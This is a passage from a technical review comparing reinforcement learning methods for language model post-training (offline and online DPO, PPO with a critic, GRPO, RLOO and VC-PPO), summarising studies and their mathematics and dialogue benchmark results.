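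The 9-point gap almost disappeared on the harder MATH problems, where GRPO scored 26.58% and DPO 26.50%. All of these models had trained only on GSM8K, so GRPO might still have an advantage if it trained on harder problems. Li suggests that much of the difference on GSM8K came from writing answers in the expected format, which would help less on a different test.

Changing DPO's loss did little to close the gap. Li trained 19 variants of DPO five times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the original. At 7 billion parameters, DPO raised the model's GSM8K score from 75.8% to 83.9%, while supervised training barely changed it. Li did no reinforcement learning at that size, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

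DPO also did better in one test of instruction following. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that writes plans for a separate policy to carry out. The policy succeeded 21% of the time with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The researchers argue that DPO suits the task because the planner only has to rank plans for the same instruction, and reward sizes vary a lot between instructions. But GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so this may not explain the small difference.

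None of these later studies repeated the competitive programming tests, where PPO's lead had been largest. Even on mathematics, poor tuning could account for a gap as large as the one Li found. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), DPO's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks depended heavily on its learning rate:

| DPO learning rate | Average score |
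|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 38.9 |
| 0.000001 | 39.2 |
| 0.000005 | 47.9 |
| 0.00001 | 34.6 |

Changing β, the strength of DPO's penalty, from 0.05 to 0.3 changed the average score by only about 3 points. Xu and colleagues trained DPO at a learning rate of 0.000001, as did Li. In this table, that rate scored almost 9 points below the best one. The best rate depends on the model and the data, so DPO may not have lost that much in their experiments, but neither study reports trying a higher rate.

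## Does the advantage come from PPO or from fresh samples?

Offline DPO lacks PPO's fresh responses as well as its critic and clipping. If fresh responses explain most of PPO's lead, DPO should close most of the gap when it trains on them too.

Fresh responses could matter because a model's mistakes change as it learns. Suppose a mathematics model skips steps, and its preference pairs teach it to write out every step. It may then start padding its solutions with pointless checks. The pairs contain no padded solutions, so offline DPO can't correct the padding. An online method would sample padded solutions and, if they score badly, make them less likely.

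### How DPO can use fresh pairs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become the preferred and rejected halves of a pair.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs.
5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the loop repeats.

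Online DPO needs a source of rewards but no critic. If the reward is verifiable, a program scores the answers, and each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. If a reward model scores them instead, online DPO would take 140 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier memory table, the same as critic-free reinforcement learning and 112 GB less than PPO.

Semi-online DPO refreshes its samples less often than fully online DPO. A separate copy of the policy generates the responses, and the latest version replaces that copy after every s updates. In a run of 1,000 updates, s = 100 means ten sets of samples, s = 1 is fully online, and an s longer than the run is offline. Iterative DPO usually refreshes even less often, after each full pass through a dataset. Less frequent refreshing is more efficient because the copy can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel.

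### Changing only the refresh rate

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied s while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss. The responses in their offline run came from the starting model and were scored in the same way as the online ones. The comparison therefore measures the effect of stale samples separately from the effect of learning from another model's text.

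For mathematics, a program checked answers to problems from a collection called NuminaMath. For instruction following, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged them on Arena-Hard:

| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
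| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval. For math, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one. Training at the same interval was too unstable for instruction following, where the model went through all 1,000 prompts in 32 updates.

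The GRPO runs had no critic, and they made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The two online methods therefore beat offline DPO by wide margins without help from a critic or clipping. But Lanchantin and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results can't show whether a critic would have added to the gains.

The form of the loss seemed to matter much less than the samples. Neither pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one nor adding GRPO's loss to DPO's made a substantial difference. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, a common remedy when DPO makes those responses less likely, didn't help either, because their probability had not fallen much. Fresh samples may therefore prevent some of the likelihood displacement that offline DPO causes.

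Online DPO still needed careful tuning. In mathematics, responses could become extremely short and less accurate unless the team updated the reference model along with the sampler. In instruction following, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The instruction-following training also cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, so the benefit of fresh samples depends on the reward used to score them.

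### Iterative DPO against PPO in mathematics

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared iterative DPO with PPO itself in RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, an open-source project. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarded correct answers with a rule, and paired the best and worst of several responses in each round. PPO came out ahead when both methods started from the base model:

| | Average of five benchmarks | AIME 2024 | Average of the other four |
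|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.2 | 16.7 | 33.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.0 | 26.7 | 52.0 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 43.3 | 53.9 |
| Supervised training, then iterative DPO | 51.8 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which PPO solved 13 and iterative DPO solved 8. That difference of five problems accounts for most of the gap in the overall average. But PPO also led by 50.5 to 44.1 when RLHFlow trained models with each method on a smaller set of problems, and that lead was just as large without AIME.

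Iterative DPO matched PPO's overall average when it started from a model with supervised training. This comparison favors DPO, because the supervised stage alone had raised the average to 44.4 and the PPO model had no such stage.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), a team that included some of the same researchers, repeated the comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* without AIME, which they considered too noisy. They averaged scores on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The base model scored 23.6, iterative DPO 48.8 and PPO 52.5. PPO's lead over DPO came mostly from Minerva Math, and the two were level on OlympiadBench. The DPO runs used different code from the others, which could explain some of the difference.

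The critic probably doesn't explain PPO's lead in this study, because a plain policy gradient without a critic reached 53.9 and GRPO reached 56.3. Even RAFT, which samples responses and trains only on the correct ones as if they were demonstrations, scored 52.3.

Clipping helped RAFT. Adding importance weights and clipping raised its score to 56.1, but adding the weights without clipping made it learn less well than ordinary RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping matters even when it is rare, because it limits the few updates that would otherwise take the policy far from its samples.

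Developers can also use online DPO after reinforcement learning. In *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) applied it to a vision-language model they had already trained with GRPO, and gained 1.3 points on MathVista and 1.8 on MathVerse. They also began rewarding reasoning quality and showed the model its earlier mistakes, so the gains may not come from online DPO itself.

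### Why new samples help without new human judgments

When a program checks answers, each new response gets a new and usually correct label. The benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain when a reward model scores them, because that model learned from the same comparisons that offline DPO uses. Its scores therefore can't contain any more information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues note this puzzle because their equivalence theorem implies that ideal online and offline training should end at the same policy.

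The researchers tested the prediction by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Online and offline runs used the same DPO loss, settings, starting model and number of updates. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The online models' win rates were 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results, so the gain didn't come simply from having more pairs.

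An earlier experiment suggests that the timing of the samples matters as well as their content. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss to train 770-million-parameter models on four tasks, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better, even though the researchers had tried many more settings for offline training.

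They then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The policy trained on the same responses as an online policy, but not when it was likely to generate them. This barely improved on ordinary offline training for three tasks, but came close to online training on the fourth, which was based on Chatbot Arena conversations. A little shuffling didn't hurt performance, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that samples can be somewhat out of date.

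Better responses alone didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of well-trained online policies, but training on it improved a model only slightly. Pairs that resembled the starting model's own responses worked better.

### What the preference data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the online advantage by how well the preference data cover the responses that a policy might write. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, and measure coverage by the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and responses:

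π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

If a policy writes a certain kind of response half the time and the reference model wrote it 1% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 50. The policy then often writes a kind of response that has few examples in the data.

Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some number C_global for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit, C_local, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy:

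shortfall of DPO ≤ constant · C_global · √(reward error)

shortfall of online RLHF ≤ constant · C_local · √(reward error)

The reward error is the average squared error on responses from the reference model. C_local is never larger than C_global, so the guarantee for online RLHF is at least as strong. Online RLHF needs only local coverage because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy for them stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model.

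Offline DPO has no such limit. Suppose the reference model generates y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never generates y₃. Both y₁ and y₂ have a true reward of 0, β is 0.1, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each. The policy then gives each of them a probability of 0.5 · exp(−0.1), or about 0.45, which leaves almost 10% for y₃. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never generates y₃. This example needs only a small error, whereas a similar one from Xu and colleagues needed completely certain preferences.

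With a real language model the divergence is finite, but C_global is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. For long responses, this makes C_global extremely large and DPO's guarantee nearly meaningless. DPO may still work well, since the bound describes the worst case.

The guarantee for online training can be almost as weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within that limit can be e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the reference model to write some response. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that C_local is reasonably small. They also need the learned rewards to be bounded, because a reward model that gave y₃ an unlimited score would misdirect online training too. That assumption is fairly realistic, since developers often clip or normalize rewards.

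They tested this in practice with HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and a KL penalty to fresh samples. The fresh samples need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model or critic. On summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than PPO had in earlier work. Limiting drift therefore seems to explain part of the online advantage, but Swamy and colleagues found a gap between online and offline DPO even when both used the same form of penalty.

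Coverage also helps predict which tasks need fresh samples. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models to write very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and another to write responses of average length. They varied how many responses PPO collected in each round of sampling but kept the size of each update the same. Smaller, more frequent rounds helped PPO learn to write short responses but made little difference for average-length ones.

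Tajwar and colleagues reused each response for up to eight updates without hurting PPO, whereas too much reuse hurt a method that trains the model to imitate its best responses. They credit PPO's tolerance for reuse to its limits on updates from old samples. If they are right, clipping partly substitutes for fresh samples by letting a developer sample less often.

Online methods can also search for responses missing from the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes XPO, a version of online DPO with deliberate exploration. The number of samples needed for its guarantee depends on the best coverage that any sampling policy could provide, rather than on the coverage of a fixed reference model.

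### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues instead argue that online methods do better because judging is easier to learn than writing, which they call the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn to prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell.

They argue that offline DPO searches among all policies, while online training considers only those that are best for some fairly simple reward. They also report that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries nearly as well as a reward model of the same size as the policy, and they take this as evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

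They then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. When the summaries had only two words, online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. It brought no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. Calculating that reward requires the person's summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it.

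Both results fit the hypothesis, but both could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, which under coverage theory would also shrink the gap. The ROUGE-L reward model may have been inaccurate, because it had to score summaries without seeing the human-written one.

The argument also depends on neural networks learning simple rewards from less data, even when the reward model is as large as the policy. Razin and colleagues' route-finding experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the argument. If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage would vanish with unlimited comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

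### How much of PPO's lead online DPO closes

In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the reward gap with PPO. The rest could come from PPO's critic or clipping, but also from iterative DPO's less frequent sampling or different loss.

Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that fresh samples account for a larger share of the advantage, if GRPO stands in for PPO. Online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on Math500, NuminaMath and AlpacaEval, and about three quarters of it on Arena-Hard. PPO with a well-trained critic might have scored higher than GRPO.

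The two mathematics comparisons with PPO had no offline DPO run, so we can't calculate the same percentage for them. In these comparisons, iterative DPO achieved 78% and 87% of PPO's improvement over the base model, which left it 4 to 5 points behind PPO. Closing that gap doesn't require a critic, since several critic-free methods beat PPO in the second study.

The largest remaining gap is in competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO never improved on its starting model. But their DPO trained on programs written by the base model, so fresher samples might close much of this gap too. To test that, DPO would have to sample as often as PPO on the same problems.

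## Can reinforcement learning do without a value head?

Several critic-free methods beat PPO in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics comparison. Most such methods replace the critic with a baseline computed from several responses to the same prompt.

### Three ways to score a group

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the plain policy gradient with an optional baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models by treating a whole response as a single action. They also tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples G responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

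RLOO advantage = reward − average reward of the other G − 1 responses

A response's own reward plays no part in its baseline, so subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

GRPO uses the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

GRPO advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

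A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division:

Dr. GRPO advantage = reward − group average

Suppose a model answers a math problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| | Baseline for the correct response | Baseline for each wrong response | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
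|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

RLOO's advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of responses in the group. For a group of four, the factor is 4/3. The two methods therefore differ only by a constant, which a developer can offset with the learning rate.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect because the divisor varies between prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the standard deviation as √(c(G − c)) / G, where c of the G responses are correct. With 16 responses, it is 0.5 if half are correct and 0.24 if only one is, so GRPO doubles the advantages in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second. Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO puts more weight on problems that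 the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

### What a group can't teach

All three methods give every token in a response the same advantage. In the example, GRPO assigns 1.73 to each token of the correct answer and −0.58 to each token of the wrong ones. As with the plain policy gradient, one group isn't enough to determine which step made the difference.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its step and all later steps, so different parts of a response can get different advantages. But this requires a reward model that can score individual steps.

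If every response in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with a hard question whose eight responses all fail, so the group contributes nothing to the update. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. If the chance is 50%, about one group in 128 will be all correct or all wrong. A critic avoids this problem because it can give different advantages to different tokens in a failed response.

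GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token in a correct 100-token answer gets ten times as much weight as each token in a correct 1,000-token answer. Lian argues that this favors short responses, and saw GRPO's responses become shorter when the KL penalty was small. But averaging also reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers, so the overall effect on length can vary.

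### RLOO and the first GRPO model

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue, using Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each model's response beat a reference response from the dataset:

| | Critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
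| RLOO, two responses per prompt | No | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, critic as baseline | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The largest gap was probably due more to a poor PPO run than to the use of a critic. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, and a simpler method that also used a critic scored 20 points higher than PPO.

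The third and fourth rows are a better test of the critic. One method used a running average of all past rewards as its baseline and the other used a trained critic, yet their scores differed by at most 3 points. In this setting, the critic was no more useful than a single number that didn't depend on the prompt. RLOO's further improvement shows that a baseline for each prompt can help, although sampling more responses may have helped too.

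*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in the same month. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses to each question and updating the model once per batch. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not in the reinforcement learning data. These gains are relative to the supervised model, so they show that GRPO worked without a critic but not that it was better than PPO.

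### DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO

DeepSeek then used GRPO on a far larger model and on much longer responses. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and the maximum response length was 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. Over training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

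The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, even though every token in a response got the same advantage. This is strong evidence that long reasoning doesn't require a critic, but it doesn't show whether training with a good critic would have reached the same accuracy with fewer samples.

Tight clipping wasn't necessary either. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself, the team set ε to 10, so clipping could affect only tokens whose probability had grown more than elevenfold. They found that lower values cut off the gradients of too many tokens and that higher values risked instability.

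DAPO keeps GRPO's group baseline but raises the clipping limit and removes the KL penalty. It also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own response. Another change, called dynamic sampling, replaces groups whose responses are all right or all wrong with new ones. The full recipe scored 20 points higher than ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024, which suggests that early GRPO runs fell far short of what critic-free training could do.

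Lian compared PPO, GRPO and DAPO on the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training used only the Countdown Game, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and the tests covered other kinds of reasoning:

| | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
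| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO and GRPO scored within about a point of each other on every test. The results have no error bars, and GSM8K's test set has only about 1,300 problems, so a half-point gap there could easily be chance. The results show no benefit from the critic, but the training task was a short arithmetic game, where a critic can add little.

Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of responses whose rewards are identical, did not help in Lian's experiments and made each training step over 25% slower. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so in principle discarding it wastes only the time spent generating it. Whether replacing it is worthwhile depends on how often such groups occur.

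### Robots still need critics

Outside language, critic-free training has done much worse. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested GRPO on five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid walk. They ran each method ten times, with a million steps per run. PPO with a critic clearly outperformed every critic-free method on every task except CartPole. GRPO did about as well as simpler baselines, such as the average reward in the batch.

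On CartPole, a short and simple task, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. The researchers suspect that too many updates caused the decline, and they hadn't tuned PPO for the task. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is at the other extreme, with episodes that never end early. No critic-free method learned it when later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, and GRPO made progress only with a discount on later rewards.

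The comparison was somewhat unfair to GRPO. A GRPO group should contain several attempts from the same starting point, but these groups mixed episodes with different starting points. The group average therefore partly reflected luck in the starting position. This could explain why groups of eight did better than larger ones, even though a larger group should give a more accurate average. PPO also updated after every 128 steps, while the critic-free methods could update only after complete episodes.

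The critic also helped by letting PPO bootstrap from its predictions, in addition to replacing a poor group average. When de Oliveira and colleagues varied PPO's settings, they found bootstrapping essential on HalfCheetah and helpful on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part arm. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite in dialogue, where the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0 and so relied more on the critic's later predictions.

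### Why language models may need critics less

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models start with a strong policy, which robot controllers usually lack, and that this makes the gradient much less noisy. They conclude that reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias that a critic adds. A good starting policy also makes groups of responses informative, because a group is likely to include a correct answer, which a random policy might never produce. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, as DeepSeek's base model did on average on AIME, a group of 16 responses will include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time.

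Language models are also easy to restart, so a developer can give a model the same prompt 16 times and estimate its chance of success directly, without generalizing from other prompts. If the true success rate is 50%, the average of 16 responses has a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. This estimate is crude, but it always reflects the current policy, whereas a critic's estimates can lag behind as the policy changes. The advantage shrinks when each attempt is slow or expensive, as it can be for an agent working on a long task.

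The timing of rewards is a more ambiguous explanation. HalfCheetah gets a reward at every step, so the total for an episode mixes the effects of many actions, and a critic helps separate them. A language model usually gets one reward at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that training can treat the whole response as one action. But the chance of success still changes from step to step, and VinePPO beat GRPO by measuring those changes accurately. So a single final reward is a better explanation for why a good critic is hard to train than for why one would be useless.

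### Does the policy contain its own critic?

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose that critic-free training already carries information about value. In a transformer, each token's prediction depends through attention on the internal states at earlier tokens, so backpropagating the loss at a late token also produces gradients at earlier positions. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that these gradients approximate the value gradient, the direction in which a change to an internal state would most increase the expected reward.

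In an idealized model where choosing a token is a smooth operation, they prove that the match is exact on average. In a real model, gradients can't pass through the choice of a token, but they can bypass it through attention. The paper bounds the resulting error at each step by

error ≤ C · √(H / log |V|)

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is a constant. When the model is almost certain of the next token, H is close to zero and so is the error. The theory predicts that reinforcement learning helps most when this signal is strong and the model can already produce some responses better than its average.

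To test the prediction, they ran GRPO for 10 to 30 updates from different pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60, where 1 would mean the predicted order of the checkpoints was exactly right.

This is some evidence that the score can identify good starting points for reinforcement learning, but it hardly tests why critic-free training works. The answer was a single token, so there were no earlier steps to credit and no later tokens to send gradients back. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which is smooth, unlike a right-or-wrong check on a long solution. Asadulaev and colleagues describe the setup as partly toy-like.

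The argument also doesn't show that a few samples are enough to extract the right information from the gradients, only that the gradients contain it on average. This matters because the usual reason for adding a critic is to reduce noise. The theory applies to both PPO's and GRPO's policy updates, so it can't explain why one would need a critic more than the other.

### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO works by contrasting good responses with bad ones, as DPO does, and not by estimating a baseline accurately. For right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and response length, GRPO's gradient for one prompt is

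standard deviation × (average ∇log π of correct responses − average ∇log π of wrong responses)

In the earlier example, this is 0.43 times the difference between the correct response's gradient and the average gradient of the three wrong ones, which amounts to training on three pairs, each with the correct response preferred. DPO's gradient also raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of another. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, the two gradients are built from the same pairwise differences and differ only in their positive weights. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form that includes clipping.

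GRPO most clearly resembles pairwise preference methods when it compares two responses. If one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively; otherwise both are zero. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO's signal reduces to a pairwise preference when groups contain two responses.

But DPO and GRPO use different weights, and the difference matters. DPO reduces a pair's weight as the policy learns to separate the two responses, while GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group are correct. DPO also compares each response with the reference model inside its loss, and in its usual form it never samples from the policy. The experiments with online DPO suggest that sampling from the policy is especially important.

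Subtracting the group average always turns the policy gradient into a sum over pairs, with each pair weighted by its difference in reward, so RLOO and Dr. GRPO also have this structure. The title's claim is best read as a description of what a group baseline does. GRPO also shares DPO's inability to assign credit within a response.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low noise to the similarity of responses to the same prompt. If the gradients of right and wrong answers tend to vary together, subtracting one from the other cancels much of the variation. They add that GRPO may work poorly when training starts from scratch, because random attempts have little in common, and this is consistent with the robot results.

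They tested the idea by training three models, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using groups of 2 and 16 responses. Models trained with pairs achieved 98.1% of the average performance of those trained with groups of 16, using an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. Performance fell most on the difficult AIME 2025 problems. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved 46.8% of them at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, compared with 56.4% after training with groups of 16.

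Pairs are wasteful on hard problems because, at a 5% success rate, only 9.5% of them contain one right and one wrong answer. Wu and colleagues note that eight pairs spread over training are at least as likely to include a correct answer as one group of 16, provided the policy keeps improving. That argument assumes an equal number of responses, but their runs with pairs used far fewer.

Other experiments found a greater benefit from larger groups. In Lian's experiments, groups of four did better than pairs, but groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that models learned most from the same number of unique samples when groups were largest. Small groups were preferable when compute was scarce. Two responses can evidently be enough to learn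 from, but the more accurate baseline from a larger group still helps somewhat.

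## Why did value heads fail on long reasoning, and what fixed them?

Group baselines became popular partly because ordinary PPO failed badly on long reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance studied this failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on past AIME problems and other hard mathematics. Under PPO's usual settings, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy dropped. The model scored 5.6% on recent AIME problems with PPO and 35.8% with GRPO.

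### A critic that starts out wrong

A program checked the answers and did not score short ones higher, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages than later ones, and traced this bias to the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model.

A reward model learns to score a response at its last token, and it tends to score a partial response lower because it is incomplete. An accurate critic's predictions stay level on average as a response continues, but a critic that starts as a reward model tends to predict higher values as the response gets longer. Each rise gives a token a positive one-step error, whether or not the token helped.

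Suppose the critic's predictions rise steadily from 0 to 0.5 over a 1,000-token response that is wrong and gets a reward of 0. The one-step error is +0.0005 at every token except the last, where it is −0.5. With λ at 0.95, the −0.5 has almost no weight for a token far from the end, and the small errors add up to an advantage of about +0.01. Training then makes every token of the wrong answer more likely except roughly the last 80. Yuan and colleagues concluded that favoring early tokens over late ones taught the model to write short responses.

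### How little of the reward reaches early tokens

The usual λ of 0.95 comes from research on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and add up to a noisy total. A reasoning model usually gets a single reward at the end. In the advantage of a token k positions earlier, that reward has a weight of λᵏ. For a token 5,000 positions from the end, the weight is

0.95⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹²

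A standard 32-bit number can't represent anything that small, so in practice the weight is zero. Values of λ that look almost the same can behave very differently over long responses:

| λ | Weight after 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹² |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 1.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
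| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decay also affects what the critic learns. Many PPO implementations do not train the critic on the actual return. They use the advantage plus the critic's own earlier prediction:

target = Aₜ + V_old(sₜ)

With λ at 1 and no KL penalty, this target equals the final reward. With λ at 0.95, the target for an early token comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens, so a critic that starts out wrong gets very little information to correct it.

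### Pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues' method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. It first freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic on their final rewards until the critic's error settles. Only then does the policy start to learn. VC-PPO also uses two lambdas. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token in full, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise. These were the results with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

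| | Policy's λ | Critic's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | none | 35.8% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 0.9 | 1 | 34.3% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 0.95 | 1 | 41.3% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 0.99 | 1 | 41.9% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two were about level on science questions and programming, which made up little of the training data. The GRPO runs are a fairly weak baseline, because DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, reached 50% on AIME 2024 with a model of the same size.

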